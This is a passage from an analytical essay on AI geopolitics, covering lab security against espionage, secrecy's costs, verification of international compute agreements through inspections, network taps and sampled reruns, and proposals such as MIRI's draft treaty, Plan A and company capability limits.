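Harris and Harris base much of this on anonymous interviews and have blacked out the details of the worst weaknesses, so readers have to take the $20,000 attack on trust. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes OpenAI's reply that some of the claims "appear outdated". It also quotes Greg Allen of CSIS, who was not involved in the report and agreed that Chinese attackers are far stronger than the defences of American AI companies. These judgements date from April 2025, and laboratories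 may have improved their security since.

### The cost in talent, speed and safety

Many of the best engineers would refuse to live like this. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told Tschirhart and Stockton that top engineers ordered to rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Harris and Harris are more hopeful, because many researchers see superintelligence as a calling and would put up with a lot to be part of it.

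Nevo argues that the strictest rules, SL5, would need to cover only small groups, because most of a laboratory's staff never have to read the weights of its best model directly. That would greatly reduce the burden of protecting the weights, but it would not stop a researcher outside those groups from explaining a method to a spy.

Security also slows research. Harris and Harris warn that it is just as bad to fall behind because of clumsy security rules as because of theft. A simple calculation shows when security is worth the delay. Suppose an American programme makes one month of progress every month, and China stays two months behind by stealing everything. Strong security stops the theft, so China has to do its own research at 70% of the American pace. Security also slows the American programme by a share *s*. After *t* months, the American lead is:

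2 + (1 − s − 0.7) × t

If security slows the Americans by 20%, their lead after two years is 4.4 months. If it slows them by 40%, China is slightly ahead. Security lengthens the lead only if it slows the leading country less than losing access to stolen research slows its rival. Nobody has measured either effect.

Secrecy also weakens outside safety review. METR's staff needed weeks inside Anthropic to assess its progress, and the company then redacted much of the evidence. A classified project could give a few evaluators security clearances, but other scientists could not check their work. Harris and Harris accept that secrecy would leave a small group in control of an extremely powerful technology. They want overseers to talk directly to researchers, not only to managers, and whistleblowers to have legal protection.

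Secrecy can keep a government's own officials ignorant too. Green and Long describe classified war games in which participants were not told what the secret weapons were and had to trust that they would work. One organiser called these weapons "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon nobody can practise with may fail when it is needed. In a secret AI project, a team that discovered a dangerous flaw in one model might not be allowed to warn the team training the next one.

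### When protection looks like a sprint

Harris and Harris's reasoning also illustrates how a rival can misread security measures. They cite reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports, that local officials told headhunters not to approach its staff, and that investors had to go through the provincial Communist Party committee. They take this as a sign that China is making superintelligence a national priority. Yet they want American researchers to accept vetting, surveillance and possibly a move to a remote site, mainly to stop Chinese spies. A Chinese analyst who reasoned the same way would conclude that the United States was racing to build superintelligence.

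China has since tightened its travel rules. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a Globe and Mail report, quotes the state-run China Daily as saying that new exit bans apply to people suspected of breaking export or technology-trade rules "in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security". The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) confirms that the rules took effect on 15 September. Kyodo, the Japanese news agency, reported that they are aimed at technology executives and engineers, but that it was unclear how officials would enforce them.

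The published rules are well established, but evidence of special limits on leading AI researchers is weaker because it comes from press reports. News reports in May said China had stopped senior engineers from travelling, apparently for fear that Western companies would poach them. A late September article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, says that top AI experts now need Beijing's permission even for short private trips, and that Beijing has extended the rule to their spouses and children.

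Such travel limits are less alarming if countries often impose them for ordinary reasons. Suppose an analyst again starts with a 2% probability of a covert AGI programme, and that 80% of such programmes would come with travel limits. If only 5% of countries without a programme imposed limits, seeing them would raise the probability to about 25%. If 60% did so because they feared theft and poaching, the probability would rise to less than 3%. Countries now have an obvious ordinary reason to limit travel, so the limits should count for little as evidence. They would mean more if they came suddenly and covered only a few people whose work fitted together.

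A government can protect its laboratories without alarming rivals if it raises security early, gradually and for every leading developer. Rivals then have less reason to connect the change with a breakthrough, but they would also find a real sprint harder to notice.

Some protection would still look threatening. A remote, shielded campus with unusually wide gaps around its servers would not look like a normal commercial data centre, so the measures that hide its work could reveal that the state considers the work special. Harris and Harris do not recommend for or against a national project, but they argue that none can be secure unless it includes "active, offensive operations" against rivals' projects from the beginning. Perrigo reports that, according to Harris and Harris, the full version of their report circulated in the White House. If Beijing believed that Washington had accepted their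 argument, it would have good reason to treat new security at American laboratories as preparation for sabotage.

### Is theft the greater danger?

Harris and Harris think weak security is already the bigger problem. In their view, the United States has no real lead until it secures its laboratories. American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies do, so a breakthrough in California might help China's armed forces before it helped America's. Some former National Security Agency officers told them they expect that, by default, China will wait until an American company is close to superintelligence, steal its model, sabotage its remaining work and finish building superintelligence at home.

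The race models support part of this argument, because theft keeps competitors close to the leader. In the earlier two-team example, if theft cut the lead from 0.4 to 0.1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Theft can also bring in new competitors. Harris and Harris point out that Russia lacks the chips and talent to train a frontier model but might be able to run a stolen one.

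But they probably overstate how much China knows. They advise Americans to assume that Beijing knows every American laboratory's algorithmic secrets. If Beijing did and shared them with Chinese companies, it would be surprising that those companies' released models still trail American ones by about half a year. A shortage of chips could explain some of that gap, but stolen secrets may also arrive late, incomplete or without the people who know how to use them.

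Katzke and Futerman warn that better security could also provoke an attack, by stopping a rival from keeping up through theft. Still, the case for guarding weights and methods seems stronger than the case for hiding a programme. A rival that stole the weights would have the model itself, possibly without its safeguards, whereas learning a building's location would tell it little that satellites would not. A government could guard the most sensitive work and still disclose that the programme exists, roughly how large it is and what rules it follows.

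### Washington's unpublished rules

The American government has recently kept some of its rules secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed in June 2026, requires agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains.

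The administration finished the detailed framework around the start of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the text on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's complaint that the public does not know what the framework contains, which companies take part or what its legal basis is. Two weeks later the government released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

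On 30 October the government refused to release another 30 records, totalling 60 pages. They include the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and privileged internal discussions. It refused despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

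Green and Long's test justifies some of this secrecy. A rival could learn from the hacking tests which skills American agencies fear and can measure, and a list of partners would show spies where to look for unreleased models. It is much harder to see how a rival could exploit the framework's legal basis. Keeping that secret mainly protects the administration from critics at home.

The silence also leaves foreign governments uncertain about the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still do not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. The Chinese government knows that American agencies may have up to 30 days with a powerful hacking model before the developer's chosen partners get it. It cannot tell whether the agencies only test the model during that time or also use it.

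## Can a programme be opened enough to reassure rivals?

A government could try to reassure its rivals by letting them inspect its AI programme, but it would have to decide how much to show. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that many attempts at arms control have failed because of this choice. Inspections must reveal enough for the other side to catch cheating, but not so much that it could use what it learns to attack. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

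Openness alone may not reassure a rival that can see a large shift in power coming. Inspection is more useful when the state has accepted a limit, because inspectors can then confirm that no such shift is under way. According to Coe and Vaynman, two states with good enough monitoring will keep an agreement even if they neither trust each other nor have peaceful aims, because each knows the other would soon notice a breach and withdraw the benefits.

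### How good does the monitoring have to be?

A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model gives an idea. Suppose keeping the agreement is worth 20 more to a state than getting caught and punished. A secret programme costs 2, has a 10% chance of success, and if it succeeds is worth 100 more than getting caught. The state loses the 20 if the programme succeeds, because everyone then notices, or if it fails but monitors detect it, which happens with probability τ. The state therefore complies if:

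20 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) ≥ 0.1 × 100 − 2, so τ ≥ 1/3

If the programme's chance of success doubles to 20%, τ has to be at least 7/8. So if AI research speeds up, a level of monitoring that used to deter cheating may no longer be enough.

Better monitoring usually means letting inspectors into more places. If the visits needed to reach 7/8 also showed the other side how to cripple the state's defences, the state would refuse them and there would be no agreement. Coe and Vaynman show that without that side effect, some agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Their model explains why states do not simply end the hidden arming that Debs and Monteiro blamed for wars like the one in Iraq by opening up their programmes.

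Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s because it expected the United States to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to check on Germany. The great powers did agree to limit their largest warships, which spies could count without inspections. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

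### Where AI falls

Coe and Vaynman compare two nuclear activities, making the material for bombs and turning it into a weapon. The plants that make the material are few, large and slow, so inspectors can watch them without visiting every site. Building the weapon is quick, small-scale work that a state could do at many military bases. A large data centre resembles the plants, but the work done on its chips is more like weapon-building, because an operator can change it quickly and it looks much like civilian work.

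States could therefore limit the number or size of large data centres and check compliance mostly with satellites and spies, as they did with warships. To limit what the chips do, they would need access to the sites, which hold the weights and training methods. A further difficulty is that states do not want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses of the same technology (Vaynman and Volpe, *Dual Use Deception*, 2023).

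Inspection is also riskier for some states than for others. Coe and Vaynman expect the risk to be lowest in a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the sites and few other secrets are kept there, and highest where the armed forces own the sites and the government hides much else. By this measure, the United States is easier to inspect than China. But it would lose much of that advantage if it moved the best chips and researchers into a guarded military project.

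Even a friendly inspector may have to withhold evidence. When METR assessed Anthropic's progress, the company could redact anything that was not public, but METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. International inspectors could work under a similar rule and publish a verdict without the evidence, but the rival would then have to trust them.

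### Checking a declared site

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that one party might want to check about another's AI, such as the properties of a training run, the safety tests applied to a model and the amount of compute in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They have to check that declared work is what the operator says it is, and rule out undeclared work, whether on spare chips at a known site or in a hidden data centre. Finding hidden data centres depends mostly on intelligence agencies and chip records. Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

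At a declared site, inspectors could count the chips, look for cables that aren't on the plans and guard the measuring equipment. They could not see what a chip was computing. Inspectors could also interview staff, and governments could protect whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider these two methods the closest to ready, but say their value depends on how many people know about any cheating and how loyal those people are.

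Inspectors could use power meters to estimate how much computing took place, then compare the estimate with the declared jobs. If a site had 100,000 H100s and the estimate were accurate to within 5%, the operator could hide the work of 5,000 chips. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, those chips could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about nine times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

Network taps, devices that observe the data passing through a cable, would give a more detailed record. A tap can store a hash, a short code calculated from the data, which would no longer match if anyone changed the data later. Taps on every cable leaving the site would make it hard for an operator to get the results of undeclared work out. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that these would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, or under $3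 million for a $30 billion site. Taps between the chips would reveal more, but they would have to handle far more data, and operators would probably need to introduce them in stages.

Inspectors could then rerun some of the recorded work. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a scheme in which one computer calculates hashes for all the outputs but can do nothing else with them. An auditing computer in a secure room takes a small sample of the outputs, reruns the work behind it and checks whether the results have the same hashes. It can examine the sample in any way, but it sends out only a signed message on whether the work followed the rules, so the operator's weights and data stay in the room.

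A small sample is enough if the inspectors choose it at random after the operator has committed to the records. If 1% of the records are false, a check of 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If one record in 10,000 is false, inspectors need to sample about 30,000 to have a good chance of finding a false one. Sampling cannot find a job that left no record, so they also need the power readings to check whether any computing is missing from the records. AI chips may also give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors who require an exact match could wrongly accuse an honest operator.

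| Method | What it can show | How close it is to use |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers | The number of chips, and signs of hidden work | Usable with little preparation |
| Power meters and other sensors | Roughly how much computing took place | Needs better sensors and models of normal use |
| Taps on cables leaving the site | What went in and out | Probably workable, and cheap |
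| Taps between chips, with sampled reruns | Which jobs ran | Small pilots |
| Security features inside chips | The chip's own log of its work | Some are common, but a rival's chips are hard to trust |

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) proposes a design meant to avoid having to trust a rival's chips. Powerful computers rerun the work, while separate, much simpler devices calculate the hashes, compare them and control what leaves the room. Each side can build its own simple devices, so the two sides don't need a chip that both trust.

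These designs are a long way from a working system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot with taps and reruns on one rack of Nvidia H200s, while the largest data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They conclude this even though they assume that distributed training works well, methods improve fast and armed forces use AI for secret work. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI in weapons. According to Astral Codex Ten, the equipment for monitoring data centres would take only one to two years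 to develop, but the blog's author has recommended grants to groups working on it and may be optimistic.

### A halt or a shared speed limit?

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the stricter of two detailed plans. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would rule out a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility where inspectors had continuing physical access. The treaty, which might last for decades, would also ban research that moved AI towards superintelligence or undermined verification.

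The chip limit does not fully enforce the training limits. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, 16 H100s would pass 10²² FLOP in nine days and 10²⁴ in about two and a half years. Few developers would bother with a run that slow, but a patient one could do it without exceeding the chip limit.

*Plan A* would let AI advance under joint control. The two governments would trace nearly all existing chips and move them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", and each could send auditors to inspect the other's sites. Auditors in chip factories would check that new chips went there too. Companies would keep training and selling models below a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts, and use those models to study how to make superintelligence safe.

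| | MIRI's draft treaty | *Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Halt until superintelligence can be built safely | Raise a shared ceiling, with superintelligence around 2040 |
| Large training runs | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed in audited sites, below the ceiling |
| Research into methods | Dangerous research banned | Published, but the most dangerous methods may not be used |
| Response to a breach | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Destruction of the offender's data centres |

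One reason Astral Codex Ten gives for not halting altogether is that arms control agreements tend to collapse. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. It argues that if an AI agreement lasts only a decade or two, its members should use that time to learn how to build superintelligence safely. MIRI answers that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so a fixed schedule could run out before anyone finds out.

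One commenter on the AI Futures Project's post announcing *Plan A* wanted to stop researchers from sharing new methods. Another replied that if only Washington and Beijing knew of a very efficient method, each could secretly run it without the other noticing. Publishing the method removes that advantage but also makes it available to every covert programme.

### If the agreement collapsed

Under *Plan A*, the world's total compute would grow about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, by the plan's own figures. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes AI research by AI about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the race to superintelligence would therefore be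 5² = 25 times as fast as without the plan, and a year of progress would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the race would be 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, and a year of progress would take less than a day.

The plan's safeguard is that each country could destroy the other's data centres. American ones would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop unless the rival country kept sending them encrypted messages to continue. Davidson doubts this would work, for three reasons. A government might need days to detect a breach, which could be too long. The offender might have prepared to defend its sites or have copied its model weights elsewhere. And the other government might decide not to attack.

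Davidson worries most about the last of these. Under nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation. *Plan A* requires the injured side to attack even though it would probably lose its own data centres in return. That side would also have to destroy the offender's chip factories and robots to stop it rebuilding, and by then the factories and robots might make up most of the economy. Political leaders could find it easier to join the race than to attack.

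Davidson leans towards freezing the amount of compute first and letting methods improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable chips. The drawback is that better methods leak to covert programmes. MIRI's draft would also leave many chips running existing models, so its collapse would free some compute for a race, though probably far less.

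Better methods threaten both plans. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes a reply that a covert programme would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the agreement. If methods kept improving threefold a year and reached the covert programme, it would make up that difference in about three years:

ln 30 / ln 3 ≈ 3.1 years

With the slower improvement of 1.5 times a year that Parshall assumes under a treaty, it would take about eight years. MIRI's training limits would erode in the same way. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would need only 10²⁴ in about four years at the current rate, or in about 11 at the slower one. The draft lets its members lower the limits, but each reduction would add sites to inspect.

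### Who decides what the evidence means?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors may miss cheating but never accuse an honest state. Real monitors would make both kinds of error. If inspectors ran 1,000 checks a year and 0.5% of them raised a false alarm, there would be five false alarms a year even if everyone complied. A government that withdrew over the first one would wreck a sound agreement, but if governments got used to excusing alarms, they might excuse a real breach.

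*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that *Plan A* explains in detail how governments would see each other's compute but has no real procedure for making decisions. NIPP (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. In invading Iraq, it made the opposite mistake of acting too readily. Governments could reduce both risks by agreeing in advance which findings would lead to a second inspection, a public accusation or the end of the agreement.

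Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that either country could carry out the plan. China is good at financing and building infrastructure but much less suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure. In the United States, private companies own the laboratories, courts protect their property and the Senate must approve treaties. A change of leader could also end an agreement, but uncertainty from leadership changes and unrest can make arms control possible, according to a 2026 book by Vaynman summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

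### Company limits and the Manchester Compact

AI companies have begun to propose limits of their own. In November 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki suggested that developers use perplexity as a shared yardstick. Perplexity is another way of writing the pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1, which means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely options. GPT-4's perplexity was about 2.5. Each developer would promise not to go below an agreed figure until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

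In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, Brockman and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to put safeguards in place before each step up.

Four days later, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but gave three objections to using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes models capable. Developers could easily game it. The limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, since they could stop pretraining just short of it and improve the model in other ways.

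Another problem for governments is that they cannot measure perplexity from outside. An inspector could test a model on a secret text inside a secure room, but would also have to make sure the developer had handed over its best model. OpenAI's essay itself says that countries increasingly see the most capable AI as vital to their security, which is a reason to doubt that a promise between companies would restrain a national programme.

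Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. The company also plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations work on its premises, with access like that of its own risk staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation on such evaluators, and a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. Evaluators chosen by an American company would probably not satisfy Beijing, but they could show what inspectors do and don't need to see.

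On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" between governments, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These broad principles would not cap compute or capability, so a state could accept them and still run a programme that frightened its rivals. The independent checks would be the most useful part for verification if foreign governments could rely on them.

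### Steps short of a treaty

A government could start without waiting for any of these agreements. It could publish a list of its large AI sites with their approximate power and compute. This would give away little, since rivals can see most such sites already, and it would make undeclared ones more suspicious. A state that left sites off the list could not be sure which of them its rivals knew about. If it omitted ten, and a rival had a 10% chance of having found each one, there would be a 65% chance that the rival could prove the list false:

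1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

A programme could also announce very large training runs in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. A notice about a training run could give its date and approximate size without describing the method. But it would still reveal something about progress, which might lead a competitor in a close race to cut its safety testing.

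A direct line between officials who understand AI would let a government ask a rival about an odd reading or a sudden purchase of chips before acting on it. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The rival might lie, but the government could ask for a way to check the answer, such as a visit. Supporters of MAIM also favour regular talks, for much the same reason.

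Some preparation would make later inspections less risky. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI sites away from other sensitive facilities where possible, so that an inspector visiting a data centre does not also see a missile base. IFP wants the US government and industry to develop verification equipment together and build one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants American intelligence agencies to get better at monitoring a rival's compute without its help. A government that could see more from outside would need less access, so its rival would have less reason to refuse.
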